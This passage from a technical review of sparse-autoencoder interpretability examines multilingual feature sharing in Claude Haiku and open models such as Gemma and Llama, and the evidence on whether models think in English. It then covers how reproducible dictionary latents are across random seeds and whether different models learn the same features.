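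Sharing seems to depend on more than model size. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* examines a small open model built for more than 70 languages and classes about 76% of its latents as universal. That percentage isn't comparable with the overlap between two texts, and it may include latents for punctuation or position. Still, it suggests that a small model trained on many languages can share many of its features across them.

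Larger models don't necessarily share more across scripts either. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) tested whether limited capacity caused the low overlap between native and romanized text. Overlap remained comparatively low in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, although both models could translate romanized text fairly well. Karne may have found high overlap between the two Serbian scripts because both are in everyday use, whereas romanized Russian and Hindi are much rarer in training data.

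### Dictionaries trained mostly on English

A dictionary's training text can distort these measurements in either direction. In the example of the closed bridge, suppose the dictionary was trained on too little French to learn the latents "French" and "masculine noun". The French translation would then activate only four latents, all of which the English sentence also activates, and the overlap would rise from 0.50 to $4/6 = 0.67$. If the dictionary also lacked "feminine noun", the overlap with the sentence about soup would rise only from 0.20 to $2/8 = 0.25$, so subtracting the baseline wouldn't remove the distortion. Suppose instead that the dictionary has the French latents, but its "closure" latent, learned from English text, is too narrow to activate on "fermé". The overlap with the translation would fall to $3/8 = 0.38$, although the subject model represents the same meaning in both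 languages.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) found that Llama Scope's latents distinguish languages less well than the residual stream does at every layer, and suggests that English-heavy training text and the design of the dictionaries are both causes. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) instead relies mostly on dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B that the research group EleutherAI trained on multilingual text.

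Brinkmann and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the Pile, which is mostly English, so they tested the Llama 3 dictionary on nine languages. Loss recovered was 92.6% for English and 92.9% for French, but 85.2% for Turkish and 81.2% for Chinese. French did as well as English despite being much rarer in the training text, so the dictionary may transfer better to languages that resemble English.

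Poor reconstruction also weakens Karne's check on a second model family. Karne found the same qualitative pattern in Llama 3.1 8B as in Gemma 3, using Llama Scope and the last token of each sentence. Qian and Scherrer, using their own prompts, found that Llama Scope reconstructed only 26–55% of the last token's residual stream at the layers they tested, compared with 90–96% for the Gemma dictionaries. If reconstruction was similarly poor on Karne's sentences, the overlap measured in Llama covers only part of what the model represented, and the rest could be either more or less language-specific.

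The main reason for caution with Gemma 2 is Gemma Scope's poor result on the European Parliament proceedings. But that collection mixes many languages and consists of formal political speech, so a single score can't show which languages were reconstructed poorly, or whether the reconstructions lost information about the language or about the meaning. When a concept latent for Gemma 2 activates in English but not in French, the model may represent the concept differently in the two languages, or the dictionary may have been trained on too little French.

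## Language-specific features and the role of English

In both Haiku and open models, translations of the same text activate many of the same latents, but several mechanisms could produce that overlap. A model might convert every language into the same language-neutral concepts and turn these back into words at the end. It might represent meaning in something close to English, in effect translating a French question before answering it. Or it might process each language through largely separate pathways that overlap in places. Anthropic favours the first explanation in its summary for general readers and suggests a kind of universal "language of thought".

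The three pictures predict different results when researchers edit a model or change its training text:

| Change | Neutral concept space | English-centred space | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert concept latents from an English prompt into a French one | French word for the new concept | French word for the new concept | Little useful effect |
| Remove latents specific to French | French suffers, English doesn't | French suffers, English doesn't | French suffers, English doesn't |
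| Remove English directions from the middle layers | Only English suffers | Every language suffers | Only English suffers |
| Train without English | Shared latents still form | Another language takes over, or sharing weakens | Other languages carry on as before |

Anthropic used latents from English prompts to change Haiku's answers in English, French and Chinese, which is evidence against separate routes for each language. Replacing the antonym latents with synonym latents began to work at a similar strength in all three languages, roughly four times the normal activation level. Both a language-neutral space and an English-centred one predict this result, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

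### Evidence for English as an intermediate language

Much of the evidence for an English-centred space comes from the logit lens. This method applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and treats the result as an early prediction of the next token. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues applied it to Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023, using non-English prompts with one correct next word. In the middle layers, the English version of that word was more probable than the version in the prompt's language. The order reversed only in later layers. They concluded that Llama 2 uses a concept space that lies closer to English than to other languages.

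In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues made the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a representation closest to English, whatever the input and output languages. Using the logit lens, they found that content words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences appeared in English first. They also found that steering worked better with vectors computed from English text than with vectors computed from text in the language in use.

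The logit lens can only return words, so it shows even a language-neutral concept as a word in some language. Suppose a middle layer holds the concept "large" and no information about language, and the unembedding matrix gives the English word "big" a score of 5 and the French word "grand" a score of 3. The lens then makes "big" about seven times as likely as "grand", since $e^{5-3} \approx 7.4$. If a later layer adds a signal for French that raises the score of "grand" by 4, the odds reverse. The readout changes from English to French, even though the model never represented the concept in English.

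Anthropic's researchers describe Haiku in similar terms. They consider its middle-layer latents genuinely multilingual but say that English is privileged as the default output. The shared latents for "large" often promote the English word directly, while other languages depend more on latents for saying a particular word in a particular language. The latents for an English opening quotation mark act mostly indirectly, by suppressing other latents that would have suppressed the English answer.

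Activation patching tests what an activation does, rather than which word it resembles, by copying it from a model's run on one prompt into a run on another. In work first posted in 2024 and published in 2025, Clément Dumas and colleagues did this with word-translation prompts and found that they could change the concept and the output language independently. When they inserted the average of a concept's activations from several languages, the model translated the concept better. That is hard to explain if each language represents the concept separately. It is weaker evidence against an English-centred space, because activations from several languages could all be close to English ones, and their average could still work well.

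### Latents tied to one language

Even when a model shares concepts across languages, it still needs to track which language it is reading or writing. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that do this in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope residual-stream dictionaries. They preferred dictionaries to the logit lens, which they consider error-prone before the last few layers.

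They ran the models on 100 sentences translated into ten languages. If $\mu_s^L$ is the average activation of latent $s$ on text in language $L$, its monolinguality score for that language is

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I,$$

the average in that language minus the average across the other nine. In most languages, one latent per layer scored far above the rest. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, latent 13788 had a high average activation on Chinese and a low one on everything else.

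A latent can score highly without being exclusive to one language. A latent that averages 10 on French and 7 elsewhere scores 3, while one that averages 2 on French and never activates elsewhere scores 2. In Deng and colleagues' results, the second-ranked French latent was also among the top two for Spanish in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

These latents respond to context as well as vocabulary. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. When a Spanish sentence preceded a French or Korean noun, the Spanish latent activated more strongly on that noun, and the latent for the noun's own language activated more weakly. Both changes were larger for French than for Korean and larger in deeper layers.

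To test whether the latents matter to the model, Deng and colleagues removed the latents' directions from the residual stream, the same kind of edit Sun and colleagues used to remove the dense subspace. Removing the top two directions for a language raised the model's loss much more on text in that language than on other text, though the size of the effect varied considerably by layer. In some layers, removing both French directions raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. For Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. The edit deletes everything along a direction, including what other latents contribute, so it is stronger evidence that the direction matters than that the latent does.

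All three explanations predict this selective damage, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Removing English features would have been more informative, but Deng and colleagues excluded English after the scoring step because it often behaves differently from other languages.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* introduced a second method, SAE-LAPE, which selects latents by how often they activate rather than how strongly. A latent qualifies if it is active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples in one language, and activates less than half as often in every other language. Across 15 languages, 540 of the roughly 2 million latents in dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B qualified. The dictionaries cover the MLP outputs rather than the residual stream.

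Most of these latents were in the middle to late layers, as were those shared by two to eight languages. Latents shared by nine or more were mainly in the early to middle layers. The frequency requirement probably affects this distribution, because early layers contain many latents for single tokens. A latent for one common French word is specific to French, but SAE-LAPE would miss it because it is rarely active on as many as 10% of French tokens.

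The same requirement is a reason to doubt some of the labels. Two of the Korean latents have labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but each had to activate in nearly every Korean text sample to qualify, so these labels can describe only the latents' strongest activations. One Japanese latent also activated strongly on fragments of Bulgarian words.

Together, the latents identify languages well. To classify a text, the researchers counted how often each language's latents activated and chose the language with the highest count. On a separate set of texts in the 15 languages, this method did slightly worse than fastText, a standard tool for the task, but much better than the same method with individual neurons. On Gemma 2, both approaches roughly matched fastText overall but were weaker on some languages. Counting also favours languages with more latents, which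 can cause errors on mixed-language text.

The researchers then suppressed each language's latents across all layers, which raised perplexity (the exponential of the language-model loss) mostly in that language. Activating the latents made Llama more likely to write in that language from an empty prompt, though strong settings often produced incoherent text. In some outputs, Llama wrote program code in the usual English-based syntax, with only the text inside it in German.

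English was again an exception. Its latents were more finely divided, with one for conversational English and another for formal writing. The researchers also suspect that many English latents activate too rarely to qualify. They suggest this is why steering with the English latents had little effect on perplexity. The small effect is therefore not good evidence that the model can do without English in its middle layers.

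### Training with less English, or none

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether feature sharing across languages depends on English by varying the amount of English in the training text. They trained four 12-layer models, each with about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. A fifth model learned only from the other four languages. The four models trained on English used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language, so that differences between them came from the training text.

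Harrasse and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model and measured how evenly each latent's activations were spread across languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the latent's active sequences that are in language $l$, the score for five languages is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l.$$

A latent that activates equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one that activates in a single language scores 0. A latent that activates equally often in two languages and never in the others scores $\ln 2 / \ln 5$, or about 0.43.

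In every mixture, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output. The model without English showed the same rise and fall, peaking at layers 5 and 6. This is the best evidence that shared latents don't require English, but it is limited because a latent for full stops would also score close to 1, and the average gives more weight to latents that activate often. The attribution graphs provide some evidence that meaning is involved. For content words, such as the one that completes a list of the four seasons, the middle layers contained groups of latents common to several languages, although the circuits for prepositions were largely specific to each language.

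The claim changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version included only models trained partly on English, so it could show that sharing persisted with different amounts of English, but not whether it would persist without any. It also compared the output directions of latents with the correct word in the prompt's language and with its English translation, and reported no systematic bias towards English. The February 2026 version added a model trained without English and describes sharing as a property of the architecture, but acknowledges that models trained mostly on English may still align preferentially with it. The architectural claim goes beyond the evidence, since it relies on one small model without English, and a set of 4-layer models didn't show the rise and fall.

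The newer version also reports that between 77% and 84% of the latents specific to other languages are also specific to English, with the share rising as English increases. These figures conflict with the paper's definition, which counts a latent as specific to a language only if at least half of its active sequences are in that language. A latent can therefore be specific to two languages only if its active sequences are split exactly evenly between them. Until that conflict is resolved, the percentages can't support the claim that English plays a growing role.

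Harrasse and colleagues traced the choice of output language partly to a few latents in the final layers, some of them active on more than half of a language's tokens. These latents draw on information about language from the earliest layers. The researchers could switch the output language by suppressing one language's latents and activating another's. Editing the late latents alone raised the rank of the word in the new language but usually wasn't enough for a complete switch. Languages that dominated the training text had fewer of these frequent latents, which is consistent with English needing less of a signal because it is the default.

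Shared features didn't give every language the same performance. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English lacked a group of latents for men and women that it had in most other languages. The group appeared in Arabic when English made up only 50% of the training data. Adding it artificially to the 90% model produced the right answer, so the rest of the Arabic circuit could use the concept when it was available. Part of the problem may be that the tokenizer often splits Arabic words into meaningless fragments, which the early layers have to reassemble.

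### The order in which language and content appear

In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), Qian and Scherrer used activation patching to find the layers at which language and content each begin to affect a translation. They chose passages that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. They mainly studied the base version of Gemma 3 4B, using 22 pairs of translation directions.

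A patch could help by supplying the meaning of the passage or just by indicating the language to write in. To separate these effects, Qian and Scherrer compared four patches: the activation for the same passage, the activation for a different passage, the average over all successful prompts, and the average difference between successful and failing prompts. Only the first contains the passage's content.

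The researchers scored outputs with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For pairs where the successful direction led into English, patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. Between layers 15 and 16, the improvement rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matching passage and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a different passage. The two averages did about as well. At this stage, the patch was switching the output to English without conveying the content.

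Content had an effect one layer later. When both directions had the same target language, so no switch was possible, the matching passage improved the translation by 1.79 points at layer 17 and a different passage worsened it by 2.35. The change was clearer on a multiple-choice reading test. Accuracy with the matching patch rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with patches from other questions stayed near the 25% expected by chance.

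Patches towards languages other than English mostly took effect around layers 22 to 24, and less often. They switched up to 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The same order appeared in two other open models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
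| Content takes effect | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Advantage of matching passage at the switch | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Advantage of matching passage one layer later | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |

The advantages are measured in chrF++ points, and Qwen's advantage of 0.95 is not statistically significant. In Llama, the switch to English happened gradually over several layers, so the stages are less distinct.

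If a model first worked out its answer in English and then translated it, the signals for English and for the content should appear together. Here the signal for English appeared first and was the same for every passage, which fits a default output language better than reasoning in English. But the patched activation came from a prompt that ended by asking for English, so the experiment shows that a request for English takes effect early, not that the model always passes through English. A logit-lens test provides some evidence that the model does pass through English. While Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3%. Some of that rise may reflect the English source text. The layer measurements also cover only the last token, and the model may have worked out the meaning earlier at other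 positions.

### Why some latent edits switch the language and others fail

Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English with latents from Gemma Scope 2. They selected three to seven latents per layer whose activating text matched the languages involved, then suppressed those for the original language, activated those for English, or did both. When they patched full activations, 76% to 97% of outputs were in English. With the latent edits, only 0% to 5% were, the same as with no edit, even at four times the normal strength. The result was similar in Qwen, but the Llama dictionaries reconstructed the last token too poorly for a test.

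Part of the reason may be that the dictionaries represented the switch poorly. The 50 most relevant latents accounted for about 80% of the direction towards English at layer 13, but only about half at layers 15 and 16, where the switch happened. They accounted for more than 90% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish, yet editing them didn't change the language there either. That failure means little, because even the full activation switched only 6% to 7% of those outputs.

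The successful edits covered more of the model. SAE-LAPE steering used many latents in all layers and at every token, whereas Qian and Scherrer changed one vector at one layer and only for the first generated token. Anthropic switched Haiku's output language by replacing groups of latents in the first few layers, but those came from a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can each write to many later layers.

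Deng and colleagues computed a steering vector from the average activations in two languages and added it only on tokens where the latents for the original language were active. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, applying this gated vector at three layers moved continuations into the new language more often than applying an ungated vector at one layer. The latents served only to detect the original language, and the full vector changed it, so a latent that reliably identifies French may be a poor means of making a model write French.

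### What is left of a universal language of thought

The antonym edits in Haiku and the patching experiments of Dumas and colleagues make fully separate routes for each language very unlikely for common content words. Sharing across languages also doesn't require English, at least in a small model. The main unresolved evidence for an English-centred space is Schut and colleagues' finding that steering vectors from English text work better. An English default that affected only the output wouldn't obviously cause this. In the training experiments, English activated the shared latents for a task more strongly than other languages did, so vectors from English text might work better because they estimate a shared direction more cleanly. Researchers could test this by matching the strength of the vectors and checking whether the advantage of English remains.

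Calling the shared space a language of thought also implies more than these experiments tested. Most involved translating words, finding opposites or completing short lists. None showed that a model carries out a long argument in the same latents regardless of language, and circuits for prepositions stayed separate even in the small multilingual models. Anthropic edited Haiku in English, French and Chinese, all widely written languages. The missing Arabic latents in the 90% English model suggest that a concept can be shared among several languages and still be unavailable in another that was rarer in the training text.

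## Whether retraining a dictionary finds the same features

Most comparisons between Claude and open models use one dictionary per model, each from a single training run. A run starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If a second run on the same model with a new seed produces different latents, a mismatch between two models' dictionaries may come from the seeds rather than the models. For example, if two dictionaries for the same model had only 30% of their latents in common, a 25% overlap between dictionaries for different models would be only slightly lower than the overlap between runs on the same model.

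In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. The dictionaries had 131K latents and were trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B. The percentage depends partly on what counts as the same latent.

### Matching two dictionaries

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers first have to pair them up. The simplest method gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, by cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The two methods can disagree, as with these decoder similarities between dictionaries A and B:

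| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs A1 with B1 and both A2 and A3 with B2, which could happen if feature splitting had divided B2 in two. All three similarities exceed 0.7, and their average is 0.87. One-to-one matching can use B2 only once. Pairing A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total similarity of $0.95 + 0.85 + 0.30 = 2.10$. Pairing A3 with B2 and A2 with B3 gives $0.95 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 2.35$, the highest possible total, but only two of the three similarities in this matching exceed 0.7.

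Paulo and Belrose also matched the encoder directions separately and called a latent shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7. If the encoder matching agrees with the decoder matching but A3 and B2 have an encoder similarity of only 0.55, A1 is the only shared latent. The overlap between the same two dictionaries is then 100%, 67% or 33%, depending on the rule. For this reason, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity, the share of latents above 0.7 and the fraction shared under the stricter rule.

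The pairing method matters less in real dictionaries than it does here. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbour. The similarities also formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so a cut-off between them isn't entirely arbitrary.

A similarity of 0.7 still allows large differences. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what two matched latents add to a model's activations. Relative to the squared size of the first latent's contribution, the squared difference is

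$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the activations agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two latents activate identically, so that $r = \rho = 1$, a similarity of 0.7 still gives a difference of $2 - 1.4 = 0.6$. Two latents with the same direction can also activate on different tokens.

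Li then removed each latent from the model, separately removed the matching latent learned by a dictionary with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference was at most 25% of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. These were image models, so the percentages may not carry over to language models, but they show that matching directions are not enough to establish that two latents do the same job.

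### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose studied a smaller model, Pythia 160M, in more detail. Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

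Some of the unmatched latents, called orphans, were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 on the detection test, but its partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A clear label therefore does not guarantee that another run would find the same latent, though latents that recurred in more dictionaries had better explanations on average.

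The overlap fell as dictionaries became wider or had more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. The effect of width matters most for Sonnet, whose widest dictionary has about 260 times as many latents as the one for Llama 3 8B. But Paulo and Belrose generally used the same number of training tokens at every width, so the wider dictionaries may have overlapped less partly because they were further from convergence.

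Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found higher overlap and a less consistent effect of width. Their main experiment used 96 TopK dictionaries for the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. On average, a latent had a counterpart with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other dictionaries. They matched latents by nearest neighbour, but the Hungarian algorithm gave nearly the same matches. The 75% doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because this matching rule is more lenient, with no encoder condition, and the model, location and width also differ.

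They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were:

| Layer | Stable, 16K | Stable, 66K | Unstable, 16K | Unstable, 66K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65% | 59% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 12 | 56% | 48% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 18 | 68% | 51% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Widening the dictionary reduced the share of stable latents at all three layers. In GPT-2, however, it raised that share at layer 4 and barely changed it at layer 7. All of these dictionaries are much narrower than those used for Sonnet and GPT-4, so these results can't show how many latents would reappear after retraining at those widths.

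### ReLU, TopK and other dictionary types

The sparsity rule had a larger effect than width. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Dictionary type | Active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
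|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At a similar number of active latents, the ReLU dictionary is much more stable than the TopK one but reconstructs worse. That trade-off doesn't fully explain the difference in stability, because the second ReLU dictionary and the first TopK one explain almost the same variance, but their stable shares differ by about 14 points. JumpReLU, the rule in both Gemma Scope suites, falls in between. Longer training reduced the unstable share in TopK dictionaries at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

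Theory might suggest the opposite ranking. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) draw on a theorem about when a sparse decomposition is unique. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs suitably varied data perfectly with at most $k$ active latents, and no two different sets of $k$ activations produce the same vector. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions must then have the same directions, apart from their order and scale. TopK fixes $k$ directly, so it should meet the theorem's conditions more easily than an L1 penalty.

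On artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. But they set $k$ to the true number of active features. In a real language model, that number is unknown and probably varies between tokens, and reconstruction is never perfect. The GPT-2 results are therefore a better guide to Sonnet and GPT-4 than the results on artificial data.

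Song and colleagues also reached an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries trained on a language model's activations. This doesn't mean that 80% of the latents matched. In the example with three latents, the best one-to-one pairing has an average similarity of 0.78, but only one latent is shared.

Changing the training objective can also reduce stability. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small. Dictionaries trained in the usual way, to reconstruct activations, had similar latents across seeds, but those trained only to preserve the model's predictions did not. Quite different sets of latents can therefore support nearly the same output. The latents were again similar across seeds when the dictionaries also had to preserve the activations at later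 layers.

Llama Scope compares dictionaries of different types rather than different random seeds. For every latent in a 32K TopK dictionary at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, it finds the most similar latent in a ReLU dictionary of the same width. The similarities are much higher than between random dictionaries, and the paper concludes that the two types share a "universal feature geometry". But random directions are a weak baseline, as they were for the latents about historical events, because a similarity can be far above chance and still far below 0.7. The paper plots the distribution of similarities but doesn't state what share of latents passed any threshold for a match. Several TopK latents could also have had the same nearest ReLU latent.

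### What stable and unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues found that zeroing GPT-2's unstable latents, those that change between runs, affected the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than zeroing stable ones. The average stable latent was active on 0.44% of tokens and the average unstable one on 0.18%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. The effect was smaller even though the unstable group accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations. If unstable latents had contributed most to the reconstruction, seed dependence would undermine nearly everything researchers learn from a dictionary.

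Stable and unstable latents also responded to different things. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, 39% of the explanations for unstable latents mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable latents activated on words starting with "Div" or containing "wr", while typical stable ones activated on the phrase "no longer" or on reflexive pronouns. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with 88% accuracy, on a balanced test of 100 latents.

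Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents result from basis ambiguity rather than noise. In basis ambiguity, several sets of directions can describe the same part of the activation space about equally well. Suppose activations in a plane point evenly in all directions. Since latents can't be negative, a dictionary needs at least three directions to cover the plane. One run might place them at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two active latents, so training doesn't favor either set. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, which gives them a similarity of 0.5. The dictionaries therefore share no latents by the usual threshold, even though they cover the same plane.

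One artificial dataset had 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. Dictionaries trained on it with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries found much the same region for those 20, with agreement well above chance.

In GPT-2, the main directions of one dictionary's unstable latents captured most of the variation in a second dictionary's unstable latents that the second dictionary's own main directions captured. The region these latents span is much larger than a plane, though. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the latents spread over, was 59% to 65% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable latents. A random subspace covering 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a random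 vector's squared length on average, so some agreement between such large regions is unsurprising. Basis ambiguity could plausibly explain many unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain all of them.

They also tried to build a better dictionary from the repeated runs. They pooled the latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK dictionary. The method requires several training runs instead of one. The final training also made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions help reconstruction.

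### Repeated runs in the open suites

Gemma Scope can't be used to measure how much its latents depend on the random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the suite started from the same seed. Latents at neighbouring layers may therefore be similar partly because their dictionaries started from the same random weights.

Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries retrained with different random seeds at four layers of each Gemma 3 model, for one combination of width and L0 per type of dictionary. McDougall and colleagues don't compare these retrained dictionaries in their evaluation, and nobody else appears to have published a comparison. Such a comparison could cover five model sizes, but it would be an imperfect guide to Sonnet's dictionaries because Gemma Scope 2 uses a Matryoshka loss and a JumpReLU rule.

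The amount of training data also affects which latents a dictionary learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with references trained on more data (500 million tokens), using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. With a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, 2% of latents were shared after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. For ReLU, the shares were 28% and 47%. Reconstruction was close to the reference at 50 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the latents have settled. Two of the three matched pairs they present have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the dictionaries started from the same initial weights. If so, runs with different seeds might match less.

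### A single named latent in a closed model

None of the studies of Sonnet, GPT-4 and Haiku appears to report what share of latents would reappear if a dictionary were retrained with a new seed. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two separately trained one-layer models, so the subject model differed as well as the dictionary. Sonnet's three dictionaries, which differ in width, provide some indirect evidence because each has a latent for San Francisco. Such examples don't show how often the millions of other latents would reappear.

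The missing rate doesn't invalidate experiments on a particular latent. If the Golden Gate Bridge latent activates on text about the bridge in six languages, Sonnet has a direction that carries this information, whether or not another run would find it. We still don't know whether a second dictionary would have one latent for the bridge, divide it between several, or represent it through broader latents. Claims about the number of latents for a concept, or the boundary of one latent, need repeated runs. Lindsey and colleagues usually edited groups of related latents in Haiku. These edits should be less sensitive to the seed if another dictionary would divide the same region differently.

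Existing results give mixed evidence on whether retraining Sonnet's dictionaries would find the same features. The dictionaries use ReLU with an L1 penalty, the most stable type in the GPT-2 comparison, and a latent for a landmark is more like the stable latents than like one for words containing "wr". But the widest dictionary is far wider than any that researchers have retrained in open models, and many of its latents are for rare concepts. GPT-4's dictionary is also very wide, and it uses TopK, which is less stable than ReLU with an L1 penalty.

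Seed dependence also weakens the evidence from a missing latent. If a latent for some concept appears in 30% of training runs on an open model, a single dictionary will lack it 70% of the time. With five independent runs, the chance of finding it at least once rises to $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Researchers who fail to find a counterpart to one of Sonnet's latents could retrain the open dictionary a few times before concluding that the models differ.

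Song and colleagues argue that repeated runs are especially valuable when outsiders can't inspect the training data, because a feature that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of one run. In a later version of their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, they propose routinely reporting consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish that figure for their dictionaries without releasing any weights.

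## Whether different models have the same features

Retraining a dictionary on the same model recovers only some of its latents, which limits how closely dictionaries for two different models can agree. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with the same design and text but different random seeds, then trained a dictionary with 4,096 latents on each. For each latent in one dictionary, they found the latent in the other whose activations correlated most closely with it over about 41 million tokens. The median of these best correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. The latents they had studied in detail matched better, with correlations of 0.85 for base64, 0.91 for Arabic script, and 0.92 for both Hebrew and DNA sequences.

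Bricken and colleagues considered this a minimal form of universality because the two models differed only in their random seeds. As evidence for a broader form, they pointed to similar neurons for base64 and hexadecimal text in earlier models with a different activation function. But they noticed these similarities by comparing descriptions and did not measure them.

### Activations, geometry and effects

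Two models share a feature in the weakest sense when a latent in each activates on the same text. To test this, researchers run both models on the same passages and correlate the activations. This is simplest when the models split text into the same tokens.

A stronger claim is that the latents are also arranged the same way. Researchers can't compare directions across models directly, because each model has its own coordinates. Suppose one model represents Monday as $(1, 0)$, Tuesday as $(0.8, 0.6)$ and a bridge as $(0, 1)$, and another rotates all three by 90°, to $(0, 1)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The two Monday directions have a cosine similarity of 0, but in both models Monday is 0.63 from Tuesday and 1.41 from the bridge. A test of geometry therefore has to compare the relations between latents in one model with those in the other.

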